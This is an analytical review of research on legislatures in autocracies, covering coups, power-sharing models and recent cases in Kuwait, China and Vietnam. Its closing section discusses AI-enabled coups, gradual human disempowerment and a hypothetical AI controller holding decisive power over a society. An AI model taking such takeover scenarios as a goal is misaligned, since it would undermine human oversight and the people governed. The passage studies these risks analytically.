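The binding view concerns the danger that the ruler's own allies will remove him. Kim and Sudduth's *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* separates this danger from coups by outsiders. In a *reshuffling coup*, members of the ruling group replace the leader but keep the regime, as Argentina's officers did in 1970. In a *regime-change coup*, people shut out of the ruling group remove the whole group, as Egyptian officers did when they ended the monarchy in 1952. Of 310 coup attempts between 1946 and 2010, 117 were reshuffling coups and 193 regime-change coups.

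Kim and Sudduth expected legislatures to prevent only reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but keep the regime. Ministers and senior generals can use meetings to monitor the leader and coordinate against him, so they have less need for a coup. A colonel who wants to abolish the monarchy can't do so through the king's parliament, and watching others enjoy its benefits may make him angrier.

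They tested this on 118 autocracies. To make the comparison fairer, they matched country-years with and without a legislature on income, growth, population, years since the last coup, whether the Cold War had ended, and whether the leader came from the army. Converted from their coefficients, the estimated changes in the odds of an attempt in a given year are:

| | Reshuffling coup | Regime-change coup |
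|---|---|---|
| Any legislature | 45% lower | 9% lower |
| Legislature without opposition parties | 66% lower | 11% lower |
| Legislature with opposition parties | 22% lower | 6% lower |

Only the top two figures in the middle column are statistically distinguishable from zero. Reshuffling coups are rare to begin with, so having a legislature lowers the risk from about 4 per cent a year to about 2 per cent.

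This is the best cross-national evidence for the binding view. The effect appears where that view predicts it, and it is largest in chambers with only the regime's own people. This pattern also fits Kaire's argument that newcomers make it harder for elites to act together.

However, the effect attributed to the legislature may come from the ruling party. Kim and Sudduth estimated the effects of parties and legislatures in separate models and found that both reduced reshuffling coups by about the same amount. A regime whose legislature has no opposition will usually have a strong party. Kim and Sudduth's own example is China, where Deng Xiaoping's reforms had the Politburo Standing Committee meeting weekly and the full Politburo monthly. Both are Party bodies that do not depend on the National People's Congress.

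The finding that legislatures don't prevent regime-change coups is less certain than Kim and Sudduth suggest. They call an effect meaningful only if it cuts the risk by at least 80 per cent of its average level, so an institution that halved the number of these coups could be classed as negligible. The standard error in their main model is a better guide, and it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 37 per cent in the odds of such a coup to a rise of about 75 per cent. A large protective effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

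Even if the effect is zero, Kim and Sudduth's explanation needs more support. They think that legislatures deter these coups by building popular support for the regime and provoke them by making excluded officers resentful, and that the two effects cancel out. But they didn't measure the resentment, and a simpler explanation would be that officers stationed far from the capital pay no attention to the legislature.

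### When the legislature has real power

Most of these studies measure only whether a legislature exists or which parties sit in it. These are poor measures of power-sharing because they don't distinguish a legislature that only endorses the ruler's decisions from one that controls the budget. *The Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset* (Hecht 2025) instead estimates how much real influence each legislature had over policy and state resources. It covers 6,814 country-years from 1946 to 2023 and includes hybrid regimes as well as full autocracies.

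Nobody can observe this influence directly, so Hecht used a *dynamic latent variable model*, which infers a hidden ("latent") quantity from several visible signs that should rise and fall with it. "Dynamic" means that the estimate for each year also draws on the years around it, since a legislature rarely becomes powerful overnight. Each score comes with a margin of error, which researchers can include in later calculations instead of treating the score as exact.

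Hecht then repeated earlier studies of autocratic survival with the new scores and did not get the same results. According to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival*, rulers who shared more power through the legislature seemed, if anything, more likely to lose office to coups and revolts.

This result conflicts with the view that power-sharing keeps rulers safe. Hecht suggests that scholars should pay more attention to what Paine describes as the threat-enhancing effect, in which the power a ruler gives away helps the recipients overthrow him. But the association could equally come from selection, as in the example of insecure rulers opening parliaments. A ruler who could refuse his generals a say in the budget probably would, so one who grants it may already be so weak that he is likely to fall soon, and would have fallen sooner if he had refused.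 The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that legislatures stabilise autocracies than for the claim that they destabilise them.

Hecht's finding needn't contradict Kim and Sudduth's, because the two studies asked different questions. Kim and Sudduth asked whether having a chamber lowers the risk of one kind of coup, and Hecht asked whether a more powerful chamber makes a ruler safer overall. A loyalist chamber with modest powers might help insiders settle quarrels, while powerful chambers mostly exist under rulers who had no choice but to accept them.

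### Latin America's slow handovers

A legislature might also help a regime for years and then contribute to its end. Writing about Latin America, Skigin and Pérez-Liñán (2025) argue in *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions* that a ruler who lets several parties into the legislature avoids a revolt, but that each round of concessions makes giving up the regime peacefully more attractive.

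The model measures all gains and losses in shares of legislative seats. Suppose the opposition would win 60 per cent in a free election and could force one by revolting, but would lose the equivalent of 35 per cent in the revolt. It will then accept 25 per cent without revolting. To maintain this arrangement, the ruler must also give up the equivalent of 20 per cent on repression. His total loss is 25 + 20 = 45 per cent, less than the 60 per cent he would lose in a free election, so he holds on to power.

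Now suppose an economic crisis makes protest easier and the cost of revolting drops to 15. The opposition demands 45 per cent of the seats. With repression on top, holding on costs 65, and the ruler does better to allow the free election. In general, with *s* for the opposition's share in a free election, *m* for the cost of revolt and *r* for the cost of repression, he gives way when

*r* + (*s* − *m*) > *s*, or more simply *r* > *m*

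The ruler can foresee where the concessions are leading and still prefer each one to a revolt.

The simplified condition no longer includes the number of seats conceded, which helps the sceptics. More seats for the opposition could just be a sign that revolt is getting easier, and have no effect of their own. Skigin and Pérez-Liñán answer that holding seats makes an opposition better at organising, which would make revolt easier still by lowering *m* further. That is plausible, but it comes from other research, not from their equations.

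The test of this argument covered 584 country-years of autocracy in 20 Latin American countries between 1945 and 2010. It used the *effective number of parties*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared seat shares. Two equal parties give 2, while a split of 80 to 20 gives about 1.5. One more effective party roughly doubled the odds that the regime would end within a year. It multiplied the odds of a handover led from above by 2.76, but it didn't make replacement by another dictatorship more likely. This last result counts against the idea that having more parties in the legislature is just a symptom of a weak regime, since a weak regime should also be more likely to fall to another dictatorship.

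A reformer who already plans to hold free elections might let in new parties as a first step. To address this, Skigin and Pérez-Liñán looked at the part of the party system that rulers had inherited. Electoral rules from before 1945, which no post-war dictator chose, influenced how many parties a country had later. The link between inherited parties and democratisation held in two of three datasets on regime change and was too weak to be sure of in the third. But the study covers only 20 countries, each with only one history before 1945. Whatever led some of them to adopt proportional representation, such as strong workers' parties, may also have made them harder to rule by force decades later.

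Much less evidence supports the claim that these concessions prevent revolts. Regimes with more parties had fewer transitions forced from below, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The argument depends mainly on the histories of Mexico and Brazil.

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party ruled from 1929 to 2000. Amid growing social conflict, a 1963 reform reserved a block of seats for minority parties. After the student protests of 1968 and the emergence of guerrilla groups, another reform doubled the size of the lower house and gave minority parties a quarter of the seats. The ruling party's share of seats fell from 97 per cent to 83 per cent after the first reform, and by about another ten points after the second. In 1994 the Zapatista army rebelled in the south, and within three months Congress had voted for more citizen control over elections. The party lost its majority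 in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

Brazil's generals, who had allowed one legal opposition party, changed the rules in 1979 to split it. Within two years, the effective number of opposition parties rose from 1 to 2.6. But the government's party also kept shrinking, and it lost its lower-house majority in 1982 and the presidential election in 1985.

Both histories support the second half of the argument well, because power passed to the opposition under the regime's own rules and the opposition didn't need to unite first. They are weaker evidence that legislative seats had kept the peace earlier. Mexico's guerrillas and the Zapatistas both took up arms after the first reform, and nobody knows how many others would have joined them without it. Skigin and Pérez-Liñán also chose two unusually long-lived regimes, so concessions are bound to look as though they helped the regimes last.

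### Do rulers with legislatures take less?

A legislature that restrains its ruler should change how he behaves, whether or not it prolongs his rule. The easiest behaviour to compare across countries is how he treats other people's property. Wright (2008), in *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?*, argues that the kind of legislature a ruler sets up depends on where his money comes from. A ruler who depends on domestic investors has to convince them that he won't confiscate their factories, so he sets up a *binding* legislature that can stop him. A ruler who depends on oil or minerals has no such need, and sets up a *nonbinding* one to bribe and divide his opponents. In data on 121 regimes from 1950 to 2002, Wright found that binding legislatures raised growth and domestic investment, while nonbinding ones lowered growth.

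Faster growth doesn't show that the ruler was restrained, however. Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth (2014), in *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk*, found no link between the strength of these legislatures and the risk that the government would seize an investment. Their evidence included ratings from political risk insurers, whose business depends on estimating this risk, and a survey of investors. Few investors thought a legislature made them safer. More thought it increased the risk of unwelcome policy changes, as they explain in *What good is a fake legislature*.

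Jensen and colleagues found that autocracies with several parties in the legislature protect shareholders better. For example, the majority owner of a cement company might sell its output at a low price to another firm he owns, at the expense of the smaller shareholders. A law against this encourages people to invest without requiring the ruler to give up anything. If the growth comes from such laws, legislatures protect investors from one another without restraining the ruler.

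Barbara Geddes, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubts that the legislature is responsible even for the growth. Legislatures usually come with elections, and elections cost money. In her comment for Jensen's collection, she suspects that rulers who need campaign funds from business protect their donors' property in return. The donors make these arrangements with the executive, often the dictator himself. Her suspicion could be tested. If she is right, growth should depend on how much private money campaigns need and not on the legislature's powers.

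Oil nationalisations allow a more direct test because they are hard to miss. According to *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* (Wilson and Wright 2017), having a legislature was associated with a lower risk of expropriation in most kinds of autocracy, but a higher risk in *personalist* regimes, where one leader dominates both the army and any ruling party. This is roughly what Pepinsky would expect, since the same institution goes with opposite results in different settings. *Reconsidering the rubber stamp thesis* (2022), which compares individual cases, concludes that legislatures restrain oil nationalisations less than recent research had suggested.

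Oil nationalisations may be a poor test of the binding view, though. Oil companies are often foreign, and legislators may welcome their nationalisation. According to the binding view, a ruler with a legislature will keep his commitments to his allies. A better test would be whether he refrains from seizing the businesses, land and official posts of legislators and their friends. No comparable cross-country record of such seizures exists.

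### Why the answers disagree

In Mexico, the apparent relationship between the legislature and the regime's survival depends heavily on how the legislature is measured. A yes-or-no measure gives the same result for 1965, when the ruling party held more than four-fifths of the lower house, and 1998, when it had lost its majority. The effective number of parties rose a great deal between those years. Researchers using the yes-or-no measure would see a legislature that accompanied 71 years of stable rule, while those using the effective number of parties would see a warning that the regime was about to end.

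The choice of outcome matters just as much. Mexican presidents left after six years, so Mexico would appear as a string of short tenures in a study of individual rulers, but as one of the longest-lived autocracies in a study of regimes. The time frame can also reverse a result. Skigin and Pérez-Liñán cite a finding by Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues that elections endanger autocracies in the weeks around the vote but help them survive in the long run.

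Most autocracies have a legislature, so there are also few without one to compare them with. Those few are unusual, largely new juntas and absolute monarchies. When Kim and Sudduth looked for pairs that differed only in whether they had a legislature, they had to discard 605 of their 3,540 country-years. More careful matching leaves fewer cases, and those cases are less like a typical autocracy such as Vietnam.

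An ideal study would open and close parliaments at random. The nearest realistic substitute is an event that changes a legislature's powers for reasons unrelated to how secure the ruler is. Researchers have tried using inherited electoral rules for this. Pressure from foreign donors might also work, if the donors didn't single out rulers who were already in trouble. The researcher would need to know beforehand who controlled troops and money, since Pepinsky's objection is that these decide the outcome. The researcher would also need to record separately whether the ruler lost power to his allies, to excluded officers, in a revolt or through a negotiated handover, and whether he took less from his allies while in power.

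Even this might not be enough, because coups are so rare. If an outside event gave legislatures to 20 autocracies but not to 20 similar ones, and Kim and Sudduth's estimate is correct, there would be about four reshuffling coups in one group and eight in the other over ten years. A gap that small could easily arise by chance. Detecting the effect reliably would take more than a thousand country-years in each group. Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying changes in what rulers do, such as whom they dismiss and whose property they seize, because these changes happen far more often than coups.

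## What happens to legislatures when rulers need elites less

The theories also differ in what they predict rulers will do to their legislatures after growing stronger. If a chamber binds the ruler to allies, a ruler who no longer fears those allies should weaken or close it. If it mainly displays strength, the ruler should keep it open and let it become more ceremonial. The most common outcome, a chamber that stays open but loses its influence, fits both theories and so does little to distinguish them. Closures and the order in which elites and chambers lose power are more informative.

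### Why weak rulers accept constraints

In the model in *Accessing the State*, Meng explains why a ruler would ever accept a constraint. The ruler and the elites divide spoils worth 1 in each of two periods:

1. Both sides see how likely the elites are to win if they fight now.
2. The ruler decides whether to accept a constraint, and offers the elites a share of this period's spoils.
3. The elites accept or fight. A fight destroys part of the spoils, and the winner takes what is left of both periods.
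4. If they accept, both sides see a new chance of winning in the second period, and the ruler makes a new offer.

A constraint sets a minimum for the elites' chance of winning in the second period. Suppose there is no constraint and, with invented numbers, that the spoils are worth 1 in each period, a fight destroys a fifth of them, and the elites' chance in any period is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.9. If their chance starts at 0.9, fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they wait, their chance in the second period will average 0.45, which is worth 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. Even a ruler who hands over everything in the first period can offer them only 1.36 in total, so they fight.

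A floor of 0.2 raises the elites' average chance to 0.55 and the value of waiting to 0.44. The total is then 1.44, just enough to keep the peace. The ruler gets nothing in the first period but keeps 0.56 on average in the second, compared with 0.16 from fighting. If the elites had started at 0.5, the ruler could have kept the peace by giving them 0.44, without accepting any constraint.

The model assumes that the ruler can't remove the floor later. Meng's reason is that a vice-president or defence minister uses the post to build a following, so other elites know whom to rally around if the ruler cheats. That seems right as long as the following lasts. But the model doesn't cover a ruler who finds a way to break up that following, and this case matters most for rulers who start weak and become strong.

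Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* illustrates the argument with Tanzania and Guinea. Both had a single ruling party, regular elections and an assembly that met on schedule. Tanzania also had term limits, a rule about who would succeed the president, and a cabinet whose members stayed long enough to have influence. In Guinea, President Sékou Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for over half his time in office, and the defence ministers he appointed lasted less than three years on average. Guinea's assembly met twice a year to endorse what he sent it. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved the assembly.

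Meng finds that across 46 African countries between 1960 and 2010, rulers who started weak and accepted constraints on their power faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak rulers who did not. Some of the difference may come from rulers who fell before they had time to set up any rules. Her work supports the idea that weak rulers limit their own power, but it gives little reason to think that they use legislatures to do it, because the constraints she measures are in the cabinet and the constitution's rules on succession.

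### How legislatures lose their powers

Wilson and Woldense (2019), in *Contested or established?*, tracked 16 powers of legislatures in 181 countries from 1900 to 2017. Six are legal powers, such as whether a declaration of war needs the legislature's approval. The other ten concern practice, such as whether the legislature would probably investigate a government that broke the constitution. They recorded each power as present or absent and counted how many each legislature had.

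In the least democratic third of the data, legislatures had 3.7 powers on average, compared with 6.3 in the middle third and 9.9 in the most democratic third. When a legislature's number of powers changed from one year to the next, 80 per cent of the changes involved a single power. Losses were more gradual than gains, with 86 per cent of falls and 76 per cent of rises involving only one power. A few legislatures went from two powers to ten in a year, but none lost that many in a year.

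This suggests that rulers usually weaken legislatures a little at a time. But the count probably leaves out closures, because experts can't assess the powers of a chamber that no longer exists. If it included them, closures like those in Brazil under Getúlio Vargas should have appeared as sudden large falls. The yes-or-no scoring also misses powers that shrink without disappearing.

Brazil's rulers have taken both routes. Vargas abolished the legislature and ruled without one for most of his roughly 15 years as dictator, while the generals who took over in 1964 mostly kept Congress but cut its powers by decree. Wilson and Woldense cite Tunisia's legislature as one that gained power after an uprising, but President Kais Saied suspended it in 2021, and a new constitution the next year gave its replacement much less power.

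A ruler's personal power seems to partly explain how strong a legislature is. Wiebrecht (2021) found in *Parliaments’ Power in Authoritarian Regimes* that legislatures tend to be weaker the closer a ruler comes to controlling all major appointments and policies alone. They tend to be stronger where the regime holds elections and lets an opposition into the chamber. Before 1990, though, rulers often weakened the legislature when they made elections more competitive, so that losing some control over who sat there would hurt them less.

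Wiebrecht's result fits the binding view, but it doesn't show the order of events. A ruler may weaken the legislature after defeating rival elites, or may find it easier to defeat them because the legislature was already weak.

### Kuwait closes its assembly

Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Jaber Al Sabah came to power in December 2023 and dissolved Kuwait's National Assembly the following May. He also suspended parts of the constitution and ignored its 60-day deadline for a new election. *The United States Should Not Ignore Kuwait's Democratic Backslide* (Arnett, 2024) reports that the emir said the closure might last up to four years. As of December 2026, Kuwait still has no elected assembly.

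The assembly could reject the budget and remove a minister by simple majority. Members threatened to remove ministers so freely that some ministries changed ministers several times in a year. About three weeks after closing the assembly, Meshal named Sheikh Sabah Khaled Al Sabah Crown Prince without having to seek its approval.

Many former members have since faced prosecution. According to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026), the country's highest appeal court sentenced five of them to between one and three years in prison on 5 September 2026 and convicted another twelve without imposing a penalty. The cases were about social media posts, some of which criticised compulsory fingerprint and face scans. Three days later, another court upheld an eight-year sentence against the former member Mohammed al-Mutairi, partly for publicly challenging the emir's powers.

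In August 2026 the government also issued a decree-law barring naturalised citizens from voting or standing in elections, as Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) reports. The same reform widened the grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). The emir may intend to reopen the assembly with a smaller electorate, since he would have little reason to change who can vote if he never meant to hold another election.

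The constitution is still officially a source of pride. In November 2026, Al-Anba's *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (2026) marked the constitution's anniversary by calling it the social contract between ruler and people.

#### Had Kuwait's elites become weaker?

There is no obvious sign that Kuwait's merchants, tribes or ruling family had just lost money or armed support. The emir blamed the assembly for gridlock, corruption and risks to national security. Arnett thinks the emir was mostly angry at its dissent, and points out that the government had proposed no major economic reform during the gridlock and still had none three months after the closure. The two explanations overlap because the dissent caused much of the gridlock.

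It is easier to show that closing the assembly had come to carry little political risk. In an Arab Barometer survey from spring 2024, 66 per cent of Kuwaitis said that the assembly slowed the government down. The share who considered democracies indecisive and full of problems had risen from 27 per cent in 2018 to 41 per cent. Although 85 per cent still preferred democracy to the alternatives, the public stayed mostly quiet.

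Kuwait's previous long closure ended when the emir badly needed help. An earlier emir suspended the assembly in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, he and his crown prince promised to restore it to help win American military support, and it returned in 1992 after further pressure from Washington. This fits Meng's argument about weak rulers well, except that the ally with the troops was a foreign government. In August 2024, by contrast, Arnett complained that the United States had put no pressure on Meshal.

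The emir was probably able to close the assembly because nobody who wanted to punish him had the power to do it. A credible threat of punishment is the first of the three conditions that Meng and colleagues set for sharing power. The assembly had large formal powers, but its members were backed by voters rather than soldiers. They could make governing difficult for the emir but could not stop him from closing the chamber.

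This partly supports the binding view. Meshal would have had little reason to close a chamber that never got in his way, so the assembly must have limited him to some extent. But if binding means that a ruler suffers for breaking a promise, the assembly failed to bind him when he broke the constitution's promise of elections. The closure also fits poorly with the idea that seats and rents make a chamber safe for a ruler to keep, since Meshal closed the assembly even though elected members had usually voted with the ministers.

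### China keeps its congress

In March 2018 China's National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to remove the limit of two consecutive terms for the state president. The presidency has little power of its own, and the two most important posts, head of the Communist Party and head of its military commission, had no formal term limit. But each president since the 1990s had also held the other two posts, except during handovers, so the presidential limit gave other leaders a rough date for the next succession. Removing it let Xi Jinping keep all three posts, and he began a third term as president in 2023.

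The losers were senior officials who had expected their own turn and anyone whose career depended on them. The congress lost no legal power.

*Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) names China and Mexico as well-known examples of highly institutionalised dictatorships. Meng mainly has the twentieth century in mind, but she also describes the state constitution as standing above the leader and the ruling party, which the 2018 vote makes hard to accept. According to Wescott's (2021) review, the book treats founders and coup leaders as the kinds of ruler who usually start strong. Xi was neither. He inherited succession rules and then escaped one of them. Meng's theory is better at explaining why earlier leaders accepted such rules than how a later one got rid of them.

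Xi may already have removed or frightened the people who could have defended the rule. His anti-corruption campaign began in 2012 and had brought down many senior officials and officers by 2018. Alternatively, those who remained may have been unable to act together, as Kaire would expect of divided elites, and each may have hoped that somebody else would take the risk. Both explanations are plausible, and the near-unanimous vote doesn't show which is right, because officials who disliked the change had good reason to vote for it.

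#### The premier loses his press conference

From 1993, China's premier, who heads the government, gave a press conference at the end of each annual session of the National People's Congress. In March 2024 a spokesman for the congress announced that the premier would not hold one that year or for the rest of the five-year term, barring special circumstances. Premier Li Qiang lost his best chance to address the country and foreign journalists in his own right.

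These events were carefully managed, but a premier could still cause trouble. In 2020 Li Keqiang used his to say that 600 million Chinese people had incomes of about 1,000 yuan a month, which clashed with official celebrations of the end of extreme poverty. Dropping the event made the session a safer display, with less chance of anything contradicting Xi. The decision also fits Schuler's argument about blame, since a Party that runs the government directly gains little by presenting the premier as a separate figure.

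#### Officers lose their seats

At least 13 deputies from the military and armed police lost their seats in China's National People's Congress in 2026. Under the constitution, nobody may arrest or try a deputy without the consent of the congress or its Standing Committee, so removing a deputy can clear the way for a prosecution. The Party and its military commission, rather than the congress, almost certainly made the decisions that ended these officers' careers.

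Xi's removal of generals is only weak evidence that generals as a group have become powerless, since a nervous ruler may also purge officers because he thinks they can resist him. But Xi has met no visible resistance so far, which suggests that they can't.

Weaker elites are therefore a good explanation for the end of term limits, and a reasonable one for the purge. They don't explain why the congress is weak, because it was already a rubber stamp under Xi's predecessors. If anything constrained China's leaders, it was an understanding among senior Party members. The congress's Standing Committee still passes many laws, which ministries and courts need no matter how strong the ruler is.

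The display view fits this case better. Xi has kept the congress open, had it approve his longer stay in office by a huge margin, and dropped one of the few parts of the session that could embarrass him. But the congress was already highly ceremonial in 2012, so it could not change very much.

### Vietnam's new assembly

Tô Lâm, the general secretary of Vietnam's Communist Party, also became state president in April 2026. Schuler predicted that the National Assembly would matter less if one person held both posts, because the Party could then less easily let the government take the blame.

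The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A record share of the new deputies serve full time, and full-time deputies from the provinces have been the most likely to question ministers. The assembly also held a query session in November. But only two central nominees lost in March, compared with 15 in 2016, so voters had even less chance to reject officials from Hanoi. The autumn session passed its 38 laws within a month, which left little time for each.

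The assembly has also held sittings closed to the press. Sa Huỳnh (2026), in *Việt Nam National Assembly*, distinguishes "closed-door meetings", which the law regulates, from "private meetings", which it doesn't. Both exclude journalists and the public, though under the law, sessions should be open by default. This hurts citizens who want to know what their deputies said, and deputies who want voters to see them speak up.

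But a closed meeting can still be important. Deputies made most of their speeches on the 2019 Labour Code in closed caucuses, and an argument over a senior appointment would be much more dangerous for the Party if it were televised. Closed meetings could therefore mean either that the leadership has silenced the assembly or that it still has to consult deputies and prefers to do so privately. Telling which is true would require records of what the deputies discussed and whether anything changed afterwards.

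Two Vietnamese state presidents and the chairman of the National Assembly, Vương Đình Huệ, resigned between 2023 and 2024 during an anti-corruption campaign. In July 2025 the government cut the number of provinces and centrally run cities from 63 to 34, which abolished nearly half of the top provincial posts. These changes weakened many individual leaders, but the remaining provincial secretaries run larger territories and may be harder to ignore.

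It is too soon to say that any of this has left the assembly without a real function. Schuler's prediction has not clearly come true, but one ordinary query session is a poor test. Vietnam also combined the two posts under Nguyễn Phú Trọng from 2018 to 2021, and delegates continued to question ministers during that time. Combining the posts may matter less on its own than how much work the Party takes from the ministries.

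### What Vietnam gained by abolishing district councils

In 2009 Vietnam abolished the elected people's councils in 99 districts as a pilot, while similar districts kept theirs. These councils were supposed to supervise district officials on behalf of voters. The authorities spread the pilot across regions, types of province, and urban and rural areas, which made it easier to compare districts with and without councils.

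*The Impact of Recentralization on Public Services* (Malesky, Nguyen and Tran 2014) compared how services changed in districts that lost their councils and in districts that kept them. For example, if the share of communes with a good road rose by 8 percentage points where councils were abolished and by 3 where they remained, the estimated effect of abolition would be 5 points. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between the districts, but it assumes that services would otherwise have followed similar trends.

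They found that services improved where the councils had been removed, especially transport, health care and communications, probably because the councils had helped local elites steer money towards their own projects. Without them, district officials depended more on their provincial superiors and less on people in the district.

Schuler uses findings like these as evidence against the information view. But the improvements came in areas that mattered to the central government, and villagers may have cared more about other things. The study also covered only about the first year after the change. Councils remained in the provinces and in most communes, and officials could still hear complaints through them, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a regime closed every elected body.

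It does show that a regime can sometimes govern better, by its own standards, when it bypasses local elites. Even so, the district councils returned with the 2016 elections. Vietnam abolished them again in 2025 along with the whole district level of government, this time to remove a layer of administration. The National Assembly stayed open throughout.

### When do rulers close a chamber?

Most rulers who become stronger seem to leave the legislature open but take away its influence. Nearly all autocracies still have a legislature, and the single steps in Wilson and Woldense's data are also consistent with this pattern. How often rulers close legislatures is much less certain. Noble (2019), in *When and why parliaments are closed by political leaders*, observes that researchers have explained in detail why autocrats create legislatures but know little about why they dissolve them. Existing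 datasets recorded only whether a country had a legislature in a given year, so they would miss closures that lasted a few months and all failed attempts to close one.

Failed attempts to close a legislature would be especially useful for testing the binding view. Noble cites Ukraine in 1994, where President Leonid Kravchuk wanted to close the parliament but the military prevented him. In Russia the year before, President Boris Yeltsin dissolved a parliament that was blocking him, and when its members barricaded themselves inside, he had tanks fire on the building. Neither country was a settled autocracy, but both presidents wanted to shut down parliament, and the difference was whether the army went along.

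A legislature is probably in most danger when it can obstruct the ruler but has nobody able to defend it, as in Kuwait in 2024. China's congress does not obstruct Xi, so he has no reason to give up a useful ceremony. If a legislature's members or their superiors command troops, as the superiors did in Argentina, a ruler has to bargain with them or defeat them before closing it.

If this is right, the likelihood of closure may rise and then fall as elites weaken. A ruler who gradually gains power over the elites may reach a point where closing the chamber is both possible and worthwhile. Later, its members may become so obedient that the ruler would gain nothing by closing it. The binding view explains why the chamber loses influence, and the display view explains why the ruler might keep it afterwards, so both could be correct about different stages of the same regime.

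Kuwait may provide a test by May 2028, when the four years that Meshal mentioned run out. Arnett expected him to favour reforms that would turn the assembly into an advisory body like those in other Gulf monarchies. If he reopens it in that form, he will have decided that a weak chamber is more useful to him than none, even after governing without one for years. If he restores its full powers, the first question will be whose cooperation he has started to need.

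## Would AI end a ruler's need for an elite coalition?

Kuwait's emir could close the assembly because its members had no way to punish him. Some researchers think advanced AI could make generals, ministers and business owners equally powerless to punish a ruler.

AI could end a ruler's need for an elite coalition in two ways. A human ruler might use AI to do the work of soldiers and officials, and would then have to worry about whether the AI obeys and who else can control it. Or power might be held by an *AI controller*, meaning an AI system, or several acting as one, with decisive power over a society, whether or not human institutions remain. It would not need orders from a human, but it would still need electricity, chips and repairs.

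### The argument

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would no longer need the many soldiers and officials that coups have always required. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anybody plotting to take it. In its view, states serve people's interests largely because they depend on people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the laws. Governments have strong reasons to hand this work to AI, such as competition with other states and the hope of cheaper administration. As they do so, they depend on people less.

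Applied to a ruler's allies, the argument has four premises:

1. Rulers share power because other people can withhold something they need: force, labour, expertise or money.
2. AI will be able to supply all four.
3. The ruler can count on the AI to obey.
4. The people who build and run the AI don't gain the leverage that everyone else loses.

If all four are true, a general gains very little leverage by threatening to walk out. When *p* is close to zero in the allies' calculation, *p* − *c*, the ruler has no reason to pay them anything.

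AI would not have to replace every human helper to free a ruler from dependence on particular generals. In the earlier example, a government needs 60 per cent of the power in the country to survive. If AI raises the ruler's own share from 20 per cent to 45, the ruler needs allies with only 15 per cent and can choose them from people who hold the other 55. Nobody can put together 60 per cent without the ruler, so an ally who asks for too much is easy to replace.

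### Do rulers share power because they have to?

There is good evidence that rulers often share power with people whose cooperation they need. Medieval kings gave seats to merchants who could hide their wealth, and when an earlier emir of Kuwait needed American troops, he promised to restore the assembly. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, makes the same point about ordinary citizens. Industrialisation brought workers together in important urban firms, where a strike could do serious damage, and modern states came to rely on mass taxation and people's willingness to fight.

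In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why elites gave citizens the vote. He found the need for soldiers and educated workers a more convincing explanation than fear of revolt. Most European countries adopted universal suffrage around major wars, whereas countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But he focused on reforms that leaders started themselves, which probably makes revolt look less important than it was. He also quotes Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who said he was reforming elections "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

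Most of this evidence is about citizens rather than elites, and a ruler who no longer needs citizens can still need elites. For example, an autocrat who no longer depends on taxpayers may depend even more on the officers who keep them under control.

### Who has kept regimes in power since 1789

In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 country experts which groups supported some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. A group counted as a *regime support group* if it backed the regime and losing its support would substantially raise the risk of the regime's fall. The experts chose from 14 categories, such as military officers, business elites and the urban working classes. A group is in a regime's coalition if at least half of the experts on that country named it.

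The most common number of support groups in an autocracy is one, and the median is three, compared with a median of five in democracies. In 2020, the military was the only support group in Eritrea, and local elites were the only one in Turkmenistan. So autocrats already rule with very narrow coalitions, and some have done so without advanced technology.

The membership of these coalitions has changed enormously. The table shows the approximate share of all regimes, democracies included, that relied on each group.

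| Group | 1789 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Aristocracy | 75% | under 10% |
| Landed elites | 50% | under 10% |
| Urban middle classes | under 10% | 40% |
| Urban working classes | under 10% | 25% |

Economic and technical change has stripped whole elites of their leverage before. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the example of Japan's samurai, who had trained for years with the sword and were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. But the new army still consisted of people, and as rulers stopped needing landowners and swordsmen, they came to need other groups, often much larger ones. The average support coalition in autocracies grew a great deal between 1900 and 1980, although the number of different groups hardly changed.

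The argument about AI is that this time no other group of people will take the old elites' place. We can't test this with the historical data, because every regime in them depended on human labour and all 14 categories are groups of people.

Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, summarise a 2025 study that uses the same data. An otherwise average regime with one support group has about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the next year. With ten or more groups, the chance is below 4 per cent, even when the number of supporters is the same. Having more supporters seems to lower the risk of a popular uprising, but not of a military coup or a *self-coup*, in which leaders overturn their own regime's rules.

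Kiflemariam and Knutsen also list greater vulnerability to coups among the dangers of a narrow coalition, but their result on coalition size doesn't support this. If narrow coalitions are dangerous mainly because outsiders rise up, a ruler whose AI could stop uprisings might govern quite safely with very few supporters, though those supporters could still carry out a coup.

These estimates may exaggerate the benefit of a broad coalition. Groups tend to desert a regime that is already failing, so a narrow coalition may be a result of trouble as well as a cause. Outsiders also find it hard to tell which groups keep a regime in power. For Saudi Arabia in 1997, the experts were evenly split on whether the military was in the coalition.

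### Oil states no longer need taxpayers

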